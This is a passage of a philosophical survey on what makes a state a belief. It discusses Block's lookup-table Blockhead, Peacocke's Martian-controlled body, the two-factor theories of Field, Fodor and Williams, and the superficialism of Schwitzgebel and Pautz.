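The numbers matter much more to someone who wants a way to identify believers. If something in the real world converses sensibly about any subject for an hour, we can be sure that it isn't just looking up whole conversations. This doesn't tell us how it works, but being able to imagine Blockhead gives us no reason to suspect that our neighbours work that way.

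Dennett suggested building the point about size into the definition of intelligence, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this is a condition on inner processing. The condition is very mild, but an interpretationist who adopts it has conceded that behaviour isn't enough.

### Do the replies belong to the programmers?

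Block says that all the intelligence Blockhead exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun and put it in. The designers of an ordinary machine might instead give it general methods of learning and solving problems, and it might then think of something that had never occurred to them.

But if the trouble is that someone else wrote the replies, perhaps we don't need to look at how Blockhead processes information. Ben-Yami (2005) argues along these lines in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that Block's machine gives no support to psychologism. Cameron reports that Ben-Yami compares the machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who impresses Roxane with poetic lines that Cyrano whispers to him from under her balcony. We discover that Christian has no gift for poetry by finding out where he gets his lines, without looking inside his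 head. Similarly, Blockhead gives sensible replies only because someone supplied them in advance. If the team had entered silly ones, the machine would have had no way to correct them. So anyone who knew its history would know that it lacked the relevant capacity.

This is a serious challenge, because it would explain the intuition about Blockhead without any architectural condition. But Cyrano hears what Roxane says and thinks of a reply, whereas nothing the judge types ever reaches the team. Block makes a similar point about two-way radios. A radio can produce sensible replies only while someone is at the other end, but Blockhead would keep answering even if all its programmers were dead.

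If the beliefs the robot expresses aren't its own, it is also hard to say whose they are. Cameron imagines a Blockhead remarking that the referee is a joke. Nobody on the team that programmed it thought this, since none of them was at the match. She adds that any thinker depends on something else having gone right. A person with a badly wired brain might talk nonsense too, and might be unable to do anything about it. Some religious believers think that God settled every human thought in advance, but they don't conclude that people have no thoughts.

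Block's own answer is to suppose that exactly the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent. If he is right, Blockhead's problem can't be that its replies belong to someone else. Someone could still object that neither machine thinks because neither has learned anything from the world, and Block's example doesn't rule this out.

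### A body controlled from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), as Cameron explains it, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body with no brain, which he calls The Body. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. The Martians who designed the computer have given it information about The Body's history and a set of conditionals that specify what a typical human being would do given any history and any present stimulation. The computer uses these to move The Body just as a human being would move. Peacocke thinks that neither The Body nor the whole system of body, radio and computer has any beliefs or desires, and that "it is just a Martian marionette".

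Peacocke objects that no states of The Body and the computer are related to each other as common sense takes experience, memory, belief and intention to be related. In a human being, seeing rain tends to produce a belief about rain, which can produce an intention to take an umbrella. The Martian system takes in The Body's history and present stimulation and produces the right movements, but it has nothing corresponding to these steps. The objection doesn't depend on the distance to Mars. Peacocke accepts that a brain can think when it is away from its body, as Dennett's does in a story where it sits in a vat and controls his body by radio.

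The case also makes it less tempting to attribute the thoughts to the designers. Blockhead's programmers wrote its remarks about Mabel, but the Martians only programmed in facts about how human bodies respond. If they have never visited Earth, they may know nothing about most of what The Body seems to talk about.

However, the case is less clear than it looks, because it depends on how the computer uses its conditionals. If it stores a separate one for every possible history, it is a version of Blockhead that operates by radio. If it works out what a human brain would do from general principles, it presumably has to keep track of how that brain's states would change. Some of the computer's states might then be related to each other much as beliefs and intentions are. Peacocke stipulates that they are not, but a reader who pictures the computer as a detailed simulation of a brain may find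 this hard to keep in mind.

### Accepting that the machines have beliefs

A committed interpretationist can say that Blockhead and The Body have beliefs. Dennett takes this view. He says that if the Martian computer controls only one body, we have found a person whose silicon brain is in an unusual place, but that if it coordinates several bodies as part of a single plan, the program is the believer and the bodies are its puppets.

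To defend the view that Blockhead thinks, Dennett imagines discovering that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing witty replies to things people might say. We would still think Wilde was intelligent. Dennett says Blockhead likewise "does its thinking at a strange time". Cameron agrees that Blockhead thinks but finds this comparison unconvincing. Wilde wrote his own replies and could remember doing so, whereas Blockhead might sincerely assure us that an idea had just occurred to it. If we treated Blockhead and its programmers as a single thinker, that thinker would be very disjointed.

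Cameron prefers an explanation she takes from Child. When we hear that a machine uses a lookup table, we imagine someone consulting a table, perhaps to find replies in a language she doesn't speak. Such a person wouldn't have the thoughts her replies expressed. But nobody consults Blockhead's table, and Blockhead needn't be aware of it, just as people aren't aware of their own brain processes. It couldn't recite its stored conversations if asked. Cameron says that, from Blockhead's own point of view, replies would come to it much as they come to us.

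She also notes that people have a long record of denying that unfamiliar beings have minds. If a robot had made us laugh for years, helped with our plans and known how to annoy us, we might feel differently about it after learning how it worked.

Cameron's explanation probably accounts for some people's reactions. Block encourages the mistake when he asks us to imagine a robot with a tiny person in its head, who speaks only Chinese and follows a manual. But he bases his verdict on Blockhead on the extreme simplicity of its processing, which would be just as simple if nobody pictured a person with a table. Cameron leaves open whether Blockhead's hidden states could form the basis for beliefs and desires that are related to each other in the right way. Block and Peacocke would deny that they could.

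So an interpretationist can consistently accept that Blockhead has beliefs, but she must also accept that those beliefs explain its actions. She must hold that the robot's belief that Mabel was dead is a good explanation of why it cancelled the newspaper and corrected the nephew, even though separate entries in the table produced the two actions. Dennett can say that the explanation picks out a real pattern in what the robot does and would do. Someone who thinks that a belief has to be among the inner causes of an action will find this inadequate. The two sides therefore disagree about Blockhead largely because they already disagree about what it is to act on a belief.

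### What do the machines lack?

Even if Block and Peacocke are right that neither machine believes anything, it isn't clear what the machines are missing. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and that he wishes he could say more about what this is. He compares his argument to an objection to a definition of life: if the definition implies that paper clips are alive, we can reject it without having a better one. This is a good defence of his argument, but it doesn't help a two-factor theorist, who needs to say which architectural condition believers have to meet.

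There are at least four candidates:

- **Reusable states.** A person can use one piece of information for many purposes, and Blockhead has a separate entry for each occasion. Chalmers describes Williams as solving the problem with inner symbols that occur in many different thoughts. According to Pautz (2021), Williams uses Blockhead to argue for the one-state-per-belief condition, which requires a distinct inner state for each belief.
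- **Causal links among beliefs.** Someone who learns that the museum closes on Mondays, and then remembers that it is Monday, will conclude that the museum is closed. Blockhead can say the right thing about the museum, but not because one belief has led to another.
- **The origin of the responses.** Human beings acquire most of their beliefs by perceiving and learning about the world, while Blockhead's replies were all in the table before it met anyone.
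- **Consciousness.** Pautz describes Blockhead as an insentient robot, and someone could hold that it has no beliefs because it has no experiences.

As readers of Block and Peacocke usually imagine the machines, Blockhead lacks all four features, and The Body may well lack all four too. If two systems differ in four ways and only one of them has beliefs, we can't tell which difference is responsible. We would need cases in which a system has some of the features but not others, and we would also need to be confident about whether those systems have beliefs.

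Cameron describes a robot controlled by a table of responses, which its programmers write so that it starts out reacting to the world like a baby. It would seem to learn the names of things only after meeting them, and its later dispositions would depend on what had happened to it. If this robot has no beliefs, a lack of past contact with the world can't be the whole explanation of why machines run by such tables lack them. But someone might insist that the robot hasn't really learned anything, since its programmers chose all its reactions before it was switched on. To decide whether this is right, we would have to know what sort of inner change counts as learning.

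A system could also have reusable states without causal links between them. Imagine a device that stores one sentence for each thing it has been told and uses the same sentence to answer many different questions, but never derives a new sentence from the ones it has. Blockhead has neither reusable states nor causal links between them, so we can't tell from Blockhead whether this device has beliefs. For the same reason, the case doesn't establish that every belief needs an inner state of its own. A much weaker condition would also exclude Blockhead, and Pautz thinks Williams's condition is too strong.

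Dennett's story about his brain seems to offer a better comparison. In it, a computer duplicates the information processing in his brain and can take control of his body. Cameron presumes that Peacocke would count this computer as a thinker. If so, two computers control human bodies by radio and produce human behaviour, but only one of them thinks. This suggests that it matters how the processing is organised. But Dennett's computer has reusable states if his brain has them, and it has whatever causal links his beliefs have. It also got its information from the life of a real person, and some philosophers would call it conscious.

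Pautz and Stoljar report that Block favours a computational theory, on which intelligence consists in a particular kind of computational organisation that scientists would have to discover. He applies it to an imagined system in which a billion people in China, communicating by two-way radio, act as the brain of an artificial body. Block thinks this system would have beliefs, because its states would have the right functional relations, although he has doubted that it would have conscious experiences. Anyone who agrees with him will deny that belief requires consciousness. Someone who thinks belief does require consciousness will either deny that the system has beliefs or insist that it is conscious. People's judgements about the case therefore depend on the theory they already hold, which makes the case poor evidence for choosing between the theories.

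Block even doubts that all unintelligent imitators lack the same thing. He describes a computer that imitates you by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations again and again rather than looking up answers in an enormous memory, and it could go on for years. Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent either, though he only sketches an argument.

Comparing Blockhead's table to Lewis's map of Melbourne suggests a plausible account of what is wrong with the table. A traveller uses the same region of the map on many different journeys, so correcting a street in that region would improve all of them. Blockhead's current place in the tree also determines what it will do next, but correcting a mistake about Mabel might require changes to billions of separate entries. This account doesn't require one inner state for each belief. But the facts about the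 table don't establish it, because someone who thinks that Blockhead lacks beliefs because it isn't conscious, or because it never learned anything, can accept all of those facts and still reject the account.

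## How two-factor accounts divide the work

A few years before Block described his machine, Hartry Field had proposed a way to separate what makes a state a belief from what the belief is about. In *Mental Representation* (1978), Field wanted to know how a purely physical creature could be related to anything as abstract as a proposition. He suggested that the relation goes through a sentence in the creature's head. A person believes that p if and only if there is an inner sentence S such that:

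1. the person believes* S, and
2. S means that p.

Believing* (the asterisk marks a technical term) is a relation to a sentence, and one can describe it without saying what the sentence means. Suppose Maggie believes that there are no pandas in Tibet, and scientists have labelled her inner sentence with that meaning S17. The scientists might know that Maggie believes* S17, because they have seen what it does in her reasoning, but not know that it is about pandas. Or they might know what S17 means but not whether Maggie believes* it, since the same sentence could be in her head because she doubts it or is only imagining that it is true.

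Different kinds of theory would explain the two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, scientific psychology has to discover what causal role a sentence has when someone believes* it. A theory of meaning would have to explain how parts of the inner code come to stand for pandas and for Tibet, and how their arrangement determines what S17 means as a whole. Such a theory can treat propositions as real things that sentences express, as Fodor did, or try to do without them, as Field later preferred.

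### What a sentence in the head has to do

Having the right sentences in one's head isn't enough for belief. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich (1983) imagines a tiny television screen in his head that displays English sentences. If it displayed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would think that it showed his beliefs. Suppose instead that it always displays exactly what he believes. "There is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and disappears when the elephant wanders off. Even so, a surgeon might be able to remove the screen without changing anything that Stich thought or did. The sentences would then be a by-product of his beliefs, as a speedometer reading is a by-product of the car's speed.

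Stich therefore adds a device that scans the screen and puts up new sentences. When it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", it adds "Sven loves pasta". We could check that the sentences were involved in this by covering the one about Sven and seeing whether the conclusion still appeared. If the sentences also played the right part in the decisions of the man with the screen, Stich thinks we could safely say that believing something was a relation to one of these sentences.

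The device only has to respond to the form of the sentences, so it would work equally well on sentences in a code that nobody could translate. Practical reasoning follows similar patterns. If Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he must get a visa first, he will typically come to want a visa. Anyone with a desire of the form "do A" and a belief of the form "doing A requires doing B" will typically come to want to do B. Beliefs can have other effects that don't depend on their form, but patterns like these make it plausible that one could describe a belief's role without knowing its content.

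### Fodor's belief box

Fodor's theory has the same two parts as Field's, with the belief box in place of believing*. Philosophers took the term from Stephen Schiffer and use it as a placeholder for whatever role psychologists eventually find that believed* sentences play. If John believes that the economy has turned the corner on inflation and Maggie only wishes that it had, they can each have a sentence with the same meaning, his in his belief box and hers in her desire box.

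To explain what the sentences mean, Fodor started with their word-like parts. On a very simple causal theory, an inner word means whatever causes it. But a farmer who glimpses a cow on a dark night may think it is a horse. On that theory, his inner word would mean something like "horse, or cow in the dark", and he wouldn't have made a mistake.

Fodor replied that cows in the dark trigger the farmer's word only because horses do. If horses didn't trigger it, cows that looked like horses wouldn't either, but horses would still trigger it if the farmer learned never to mistake a cow for one. Fodor called this one-way relation between the two causal connections asymmetric dependence, and on his theory it is why the word means horse. The grammar of the inner code then determines what whole sentences mean.

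According to *Has content been naturalized?*, Fodor placed two conditions on a theory of this kind. It must explain meaning without using expressions such as "refers to" or "means that". It must also allow that a thinker could have only one state with content, so the farmer could in principle have had a thought about a horse and never have thought about anything else. Interpretationists would find the second condition very hard to accept, because they assign contents to all of a person's attitudes together.

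### Williams's definition

Williams keeps Fodor's division, but explains the content of beliefs in terms of rationality instead of asymmetric dependence. As Pautz states the account in Williams's book, a possible subject has a core belief that p if and only if it is in a distinct repeatable inner state such that:

1. the state plays the belief role, and
2. the most rationalising interpretation of the subject, given source intentionality, assigns the content that p to that state.

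Source intentionality is the content of perception and action, which Williams explains first and then uses as data for interpreting beliefs and desires. A repeatable state is one that the subject can be in on Monday and again on Friday, so an interpreter can consider its usual causes and effects. "Distinct" means that each belief has its own state, a condition Williams later withdrew. "Core" presumably leaves room for things that people believe only implicitly. Most people would say at once that there are no giraffes on the Moon, but few had a separate inner state with that content before anyone asked.

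In a passage that Pautz quotes from the book, Williams assumes that types of attitude are "grounded prior to and independently of the determination of the contents". These types include outright belief, supposition, and degrees of belief and desire. So the nature of the thinker determines which states are beliefs and which are desires before interpretation begins.

Williams also assumes that in humans these states are sentences in a language of thought that we can't introspect. But he treats this as a fact about how human minds happen to work, and the definition doesn't require the states to have word-like parts.

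### Sally and the tomato

Pautz illustrates the account with Sally, who in this version is an ancestor of ours without language. She sees a ripe tomato on a vine and picks it. Davidson's interpreter would have no evidence to use, because Sally doesn't hold any sentences true. Williams thinks she has beliefs and desires anyway, and that we can work out their contents from what she perceives and does.

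The content of Sally's perception comes from its biological function, as in Karen Neander's theory of perception. Giulia Felappi, in her review of Williams's book, gives the example of a frog whose visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. Evolution gave it this function because it helps the frog catch flies, but the frog's perception represents something small, dark and moving. Similarly, Sally is in a state whose function is to occur in response to round things that reflect red light, so her perception has the content that something red and round is there. Another of her states has the function of moving her hand in a particular direction, which makes it a decision to move her hand that way.

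These contents are very thin, since they don't mention tomatoes or eating. This is partly because Williams is trying to explain what Sally believes and wants, so he can't rely on it when he describes her evidence and actions. Lewis followed the same restriction by starting with only bodily movements. Williams can start with a little more, because he has an independent explanation of how perceptions and decisions represent things.

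Two inner sentences, s1 and s2, lie between Sally's perception and her decision. Suppose s1 plays the role of a belief and s2 the role of a desire. On the ordinary interpretation, s1 means that a tomato is there and s2 means that she will eat a tomato. On a rival interpretation, s1 means that a chunk of mud is there and s2 means that she will eat a chunk of mud. Both interpretations make sense of her reaching out, since people who want to eat something tend to reach for where they think it is.

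The two interpretations also do equally well on structural rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together. A structurally rational person has consistent beliefs and takes the means to her ends. Sally's belief about mud is consistent with her perception, since a chunk of mud could be red and round, and picking it up is a sensible first step towards eating it.

Substantive rationality concerns whether someone's attitudes respond to the reasons she has. Sally has seen something red and round on a vine, which is no reason to think it is mud, and she has no good reason to want to eat mud. The mud interpretation therefore attributes an unreasonable belief and an unreasonable desire to her for no benefit. According to Williams, the correct interpretation is the one that makes Sally most rational overall, taking both kinds of rationality into account.

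The tomato interpretation has a stronger competitor that Pautz doesn't discuss. Perhaps s1 means only that a red, round thing is there, and s2 means that Sally will eat a red, round thing. This belief goes no further than what she perceives, so it is at least as well supported as the belief about a tomato. To rule it out, we would have to look at more of her life. If she ignores red pebbles of the same size and waits for green tomatoes to ripen, it makes more sense to say that she recognises a kind of fruit. A single episode of picking fruit would not determine what she believes, even if the contents of her perception and decision were already settled.

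In Pautz's other example, an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she gets out of the way. On the ordinary interpretation, she believes that the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. On a perverse interpretation, she believes that it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and believes that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. These attitudes fit together and also explain her movement. But her visual state has the function of responding to approaching objects, which gives her a reason to believe that the rock is approaching, and she has plenty of reason to want to avoid the pain.

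### Things Sally never sees

Perception and action concern only a limited region around the thinker, which Williams calls a bubble. An interpretation could assign ordinary contents to everything within Sally's bubble and bizarre ones to everything outside it, and still fit her perceptions and decisions. This is the problem about the streets that Ann never revisits, and it remains even if perceptions and decisions already have content. According to Chalmers, Williams uses substantive rationality to solve it, but Chalmers himself thinks a richer account of perceptual content would be enough.

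Some of the deviant contents that Williams wants to exclude are like rainshine. In Felappi's example, Sally's concept of green could stand for the property of being green when observed and not green when unobserved. If she then concluded from the leaves she had seen that the leaves in the next valley were also "green", her inference would be very strange.

In his reply to Dickie, who had questioned this part of the theory, Williams explains that such bizarre properties are unfit for genuine explanations. A thinker whose hypotheses used them would respond less well to her evidence. Lewis had also preferred interpretations that use natural properties, and Williams hopes to explain that preference by what it is reasonable to infer from evidence.

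The same method can assign meanings to logical words in Sally's inner code. Suppose she has a symbol that joins two inner sentences into a longer one. She is ready to believe the long sentence when she believes both short ones, and to believe each short one when she believes the long one. These inferences are rational if the symbol means "and". If it meant "or", Sally would often make a serious mistake, such as inferring that there are berries in the basket from her belief that there are berries or nuts in it.

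### How words get their meanings

Suppose Sally's group now invents a spoken language. Williams thinks that the contents of people's beliefs help give the new words their meanings, and he adapts Lewis's theory of convention to explain how. Roughly, speakers say "Grass is green" only if they believe that grass is green, and people who hear them come to believe it too. If these regularities are conventions in the group, they link the sentence to that belief.

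People use only a small fraction of the sentences in their language, so conventions of this kind leave most sentences without a meaning. Williams treats the sentences people do use as data. On his account, the correct theory of meaning for the whole language is the one that best combines simplicity with fit to the data. He measures simplicity by how briefly the theory can be stated in the basic terms of the speaker's own language of thought. Spoken sentences therefore get their content from belief, belief gets its content from rationality together with perception and action, and perception and action get theirs from biological function.

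### Two ways to fill in the same form

Fodor and Williams largely agree about what makes an inner state a belief, and disagree about what gives it a content.

| | Fodor | Williams |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an inner state a belief? | Its causal role, which puts it in the belief box | Its causal role, which he assumes has been settled first |
| What gives the belief its content? | Causal connections between inner words and things in the world, together with grammar | The interpretation that makes the thinker most rational, given her perceptions and actions |
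| Can one belief have content by itself? | Yes, in principle | Its content depends on how it fits with the thinker's other attitudes |
| What does the explanation of content start from? | Facts that one can state without using words like "means" | Biological functions, and facts about what is reasonable |

The last row shows a drawback of Williams's approach. Williams describes his theory as adding facts about when beliefs and actions are justified to the physical facts, as a further basic ingredient. He allows that physical facts might ultimately be responsible for these facts, but he doesn't say how to define them in physical terms. Felappi points out that many people like functional theories of content because they use only notions that belong in natural science. Those people may not want to combine such a theory with one that appeals to what a thinker ought to believe.

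Williams also needs there to be enough facts about rationality. *Representation and rationality* presents a dilemma for him, Lewis and Pautz based on a dispute in epistemology. Defenders of uniqueness think a given body of evidence makes only one attitude to a question rational, while permissivists think it sometimes allows several. If permissivists are right, two interpretations could give Sally different beliefs about whether it will rain tomorrow, and both could be perfectly reasonable given the clouds she has seen. Her actions might break the tie, but they might not. Uniqueness would make such ties less likely, but it is a strong claim, and many people think two sensible jurors can reasonably disagree after hearing the same evidence.

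### What the division makes possible

Felappi notes that many people seem to act against both their interests and their evidence. This might seem to be a problem for a theory that attributes beliefs to people because they are rational. The division gives Williams part of an answer, because a state doesn't have to be reasonable to play the belief role. Suppose Sally has an inner state that usually occurs when she sees or hears a lion, and usually makes her climb a tree. One night she wakes from a bad dream, enters the same state with no evidence of a lion, and climbs a tree. On the best interpretation of her whole life, the state has the content that a lion is near, so she has an irrational belief that night.

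Williams's account, however, allows less irrationality than Fodor's. If Sally got into that state mostly when she saw rabbits, and then set off to catch them, the state would no longer be about lions on the most rationalising interpretation. Fodor could still say that it was, as long as the right causal connections held. His account therefore allows, in principle, for a creature whose beliefs are nearly all unreasonable, whereas Williams would usually assign such a creature different beliefs.

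Giving each belief its own inner state also makes it easier to explain actions by particular beliefs. Suppose Sally walks down to the vines, believing that there are ripe tomatoes there and that her brother is there. Either belief alone would have made her go, but we might still want to know whether she went for the tomatoes or to see her brother. Asking what she would have done without one of the beliefs doesn't help, since she would have gone anyway. But if the two beliefs are different inner states, one may have caused her to set off while the other had no effect. In principle an experimenter could trace the causes, just as Stich could find out which sentences on his screen the scanning device was using.

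Someone who thinks of belief as a single map, as Lewis suggested we might, would have to explain this difference differently. Perhaps different regions of the map could be active at different times. That would require some separable inner causes, but not one state for each belief.

The requirement of distinct states also rules out Blockhead, though Pautz argues that it rules out some genuine believers too. The appeal to rationality could not rule out Blockhead by itself, because a Blockhead that behaved like Sally would be as easy to interpret as she is.

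### The missing account of the belief role

Pautz observes that Williams gives no general account of what it takes for an inner sentence to be in the belief box or the desire box. Field and Fodor also left many of the details open, but they had more reason to. According to Stich, most people who believe in mental sentences are looking for the best hypothesis about what beliefs are, much as scientists would, so they can wait for psychologists to fill in the details. Williams's definition, however, is supposed to hold for every possible subject. Research might reveal what puts a sentence in a human belief box, but someone would still have to say how closely a state in an octopus or a Martian must resemble the human one to count as a belief.

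The gap also matters for Sally. Suppose someone claimed that s2 was her belief that a tomato was there, and s1 was her desire to eat one. This gives the whole person the same belief and desire as the original interpretation, so it makes her no less rational when she picks the tomato. If we watched her for longer, we might find that s1 occurs whenever she sees a tomato and s2 whenever she is hungry. The swapped interpretation would then imply that whenever she was hungry, she believed there was a tomato in front of her, which would be odd. But Williams can't use this to decide which state is the belief, because he assumes that the belief role already settles that. Saying that perception produces beliefs isn't enough either, because the smell of food can also produce a desire to eat.

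Degrees of belief make the problem harder. Ann is strongly inclined to take her umbrella, but this could be because she is almost certain that it will rain, or because she thinks rain is fairly unlikely but would hate to get wet. Her inclination reflects both her confidence and her desire. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure the two separately, but, as Chalmers notes, he started by assuming some of a person's preferences among outcomes, and these preferences already have content. Williams needs a different method if he wants to settle how strongly Ann believes something before settling what she believes.

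A further question is whether a state must play the belief role on each occasion or only typically. Pautz imagines that throughout Sally's life, experiences of lions have typically caused a certain inner state, which has typically made her run away. Late in her life, a pebble on the ground briefly causes the same state, which leads her to reach for the pebble. She has no experience of a lion and isn't disposed to do anything that would make sense if a lion were there. If the state's typical role is enough, Sally has a secret belief that a lion is present, which Pautz finds impossible to accept. Williams could avoid this result by requiring the state to play the belief role at the time, but he would then have to say how much of its usual role it can lose before it stops being a belief. Lewis would probably have been less worried, since he was willing to say that a defective calculator still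 has a number stored in its register even when the state that stores it has lost its usual effects.

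## The view that hidden structure does not matter

Superficialists think surface facts determine what a person believes. On their view, two people who do, say and experience the same things in the same surroundings have the same beliefs, however different they are inside. They must therefore deny that a pebble can give Sally a secret belief about a lion, because that would require facts hidden in her brain to help determine what she believes. Schwitzgebel and Pautz have developed superficialism in different ways.

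### Belief as a kind of trait

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* starts with easier examples, such as superficialism about cats, on which a robot is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. A superficialist about belief thinks that having a belief consists in facts that are fairly easy to observe. This is a stronger claim than that beliefs and those facts always go together, which could be true because some hidden state produced both.

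By this standard, Davidson and Dennett are superficialists too, but Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees a pair, and think less of a friend's taste if he buys one. Schwitzgebel thinks her belief is nothing more than this pattern of tendencies. Some of them are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as a new opinion of the friend, and Schwitzgebel hopes to define those states in turn by what they would lead her to do and feel. His blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) gives the simpler example of someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. She will tend to go there when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if she finds none.

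He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in her brain causes these tendencies, but a person with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel's first argument appeals to our judgements about cases like that of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. Another alien recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees. Its experiences and reasoning fit its behaviour, but its inner workings are as different from ours as possible. Most people would readily say that it finds plaid dungarees hideous. They would not say this about a creature with a brain like ours that had no tendency to act, feel or reason in these ways. We are less certain when these tendencies conflict, as in someone who denounced dungarees but, on seeing them, felt secret delight or merely seemed to hear a trumpet.

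His second argument is practical. Suppose we used "believe" only for people with ordinary brains, and said that people with the same tendencies but different brains "schmelieve" things. If Trina believed plaid dungarees were hideous and Jordan schmelieved it, we would soon want a word for what they had in common. We would use it for new acquaintances, whose brains we hadn't examined, and when choosing birthday presents. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

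This is a good reason to have such a word, but it doesn't quite show what belief is. The liquid on Twin Earth has the same uses as water, but it isn't water. Schwitzgebel's view requires belief to be more like extraversion than like water, and his best evidence for this is the alien.

He also denies that superficialism is unscientific. Research on how human beings store information covers only one kind of believer, and a general theory of belief shouldn't depend on the details of human design. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture". He used to be more cautious. In a 2016 post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he wrote that he would give up his view if scientists ever found the structure that people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. But the alien could lack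 that structure and still believe that its daughter was at school. The comparison with extraversion suggests a firmer answer, that scientists would only have found out how human beings come to have the tendencies.

### Beliefs without typical effects

Superficialists can easily describe people who seem to half believe something. Ben reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel says Ben has some of the tendencies of someone who believes the bridge is closed and lacks others, and that there is no further fact about whether he believes it.

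In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) think that inner representations explain more. Perhaps Ben had stored the news about the bridge but was too sleepy to use it, so he followed his old habit. If he had instead half forgotten the news, he would also have only some of the usual tendencies, but for a different reason. A superficialist can still accept both explanations of why Ben has the tendencies he has.

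Their main objection is more serious, and develops the old argument against behaviourism that what people do depends on all their attitudes together. Socrates drank from his cup although he believed it contained enough hemlock to kill him. A greedy person tends to act greedily, but the belief that it is 6.30 in the morning doesn't by itself incline anyone to do anything. One person who has it goes back to sleep, and another gets up to catch a train. Many beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have almost no connection with what most people want. Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no typical pattern of effects. Defining a belief by its effects would be like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes, and treating people who limp as exceptions.

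Schwitzgebel's account allows a reply. He says that nobody could list all the tendencies that make up a belief, and that each holds only under certain conditions, many unstated. If the woman who hates plaid dungarees wanted to put off a suitor, she might decide to wear a pair. Schwitzgebel counts her readiness to do this as part of her belief that they are hideous, rather than as an exception to it. He could say the same about Socrates, since we would expect someone who believed the hemlock was deadly and had accepted his death sentence to drink it.

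The reply works only if something explains why such different tendencies belong to one belief. Refusing the cup and drinking from it can each make sense for someone who thinks it contains poison, given what else he wants, but they have little else in common. This explanation brings the view close to interpretationism, a result that Curry (2023) welcomes in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*. He argues that if a hidden state grouped the tendencies together, the theory would no longer be superficial, so the models that people use to interpret each other must group them instead. Curry thinks there would be no beliefs without interpreters, much as a peach is nutritious only in relation to the digestive systems of those who eat it. A superficialist who dislikes that consequence could say that standards of rationality group the tendencies together, whether or not anyone is there to apply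 them.

### Two ways of believing something

Napoleon's death is still a difficult case, because hardly anything reveals that someone believes in it except what she says aloud or to herself. Pautz gives sentences a role of their own. On the theory that Pautz calls modified interpretationism, someone believes that p if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. the most rationalising interpretations of her, given source intentionality, directly assign her the belief that p, or
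2. she is disposed to accept, in outer or inner speech, a sentence of a public language that means that p.

Sally meets the first condition when she sees a tomato and reaches for it. The interpretation assigns the belief to Sally as a whole, as on Lewis's view, not to a sentence in her head. After her group has invented a language, she can also meet the second condition by understanding and accepting sentences, and so believe things about distant places, the laws of physics or an alien on a green zebra. Pautz thinks humans probably have a hidden language of thought, but neither condition mentions it.

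The two conditions can give opposite results. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, describes a student whose friends threaten him with a red-hot poker and then touch his back with ice. He cries "That's hot!" Pautz says the student has a false belief by accepting this sentence, but also a true belief about what he is feeling, which doesn't depend on language. This explains why it is hard to give a single answer about what the student believes. It also means that people can believe contradictory things at once without having two conflicting inner representations.

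Pautz needs to explain what it is to accept a sentence. He can't define it as believing the sentence's content, because he uses acceptance to explain belief. He suggests that acceptance often involves being disposed to use the sentence in reasoning and planning, but he admits that he has no general account. He finds a similar gap in Williams's theory, which doesn't explain what puts an inner sentence in the belief box. Williams proposes filling both gaps in the same way. If an inner sentence is a belief because of its causal role, then a public sentence with the same role could be a belief too.

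Williams and Pautz disagree more deeply about experience. Williams thinks Sally's perception represents something round because of its biological function. Pautz thinks her conscious experience has its own content, which depends only on what is going on inside her. Pautz's view implies that if an exact duplicate of Sally came together by chance in a universe with no other living things, the duplicate's experience would give her a reason to believe that something round was in front of her. Williams denies this because nothing in the duplicate would have any function. He admits that it takes some effort to resist thinking that her experience is about something.

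### Three changes that nobody would notice

Pautz has three cases against Williams's original account. Each leaves a person's experiences and dispositions as they are and changes something hidden.

In the first, you are an early human, *Homo habilis*, with a separate brain state for each of your simple beliefs and desires. In another possible world you have a twin with the same experiences and the same dispositions to behave. His brain is a network that connects experience to behaviour, but it has no separate states corresponding to yours, even on a very abstract description. Williams's original account requires a distinct state for each belief and desire, so it implies that the twin has none. Pautz finds this implausible, because when the twin has a vivid experience of a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there.

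Pautz adds that if you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you wouldn't notice. This is weaker support than it seems, because the switch doesn't change any of your dispositions. You would behave as though nothing had happened even if you had just lost every belief. Blockhead would also say that it had beliefs. The argument depends instead on the judgement about the tomato, which is hard to reject.

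In the second, more extreme case, your twin has your experiences, your dispositions, your inner and outer speech and your dealings with other people, but he has no brain. Signals from his sense organs directly cause his experiences, and his experiences directly affect what his body does. He has no soul with hidden states either. On Williams's original account he can't share your beliefs, since he has no inner states to match them. Pautz replies that when the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he believes that it is there. The twin can also believe that either snow is white or purple pigs can fly, he adds, because he understands and accepts that sentence. Pautz thinks that if you discovered you were like this, you shouldn't conclude that you had never believed anything.

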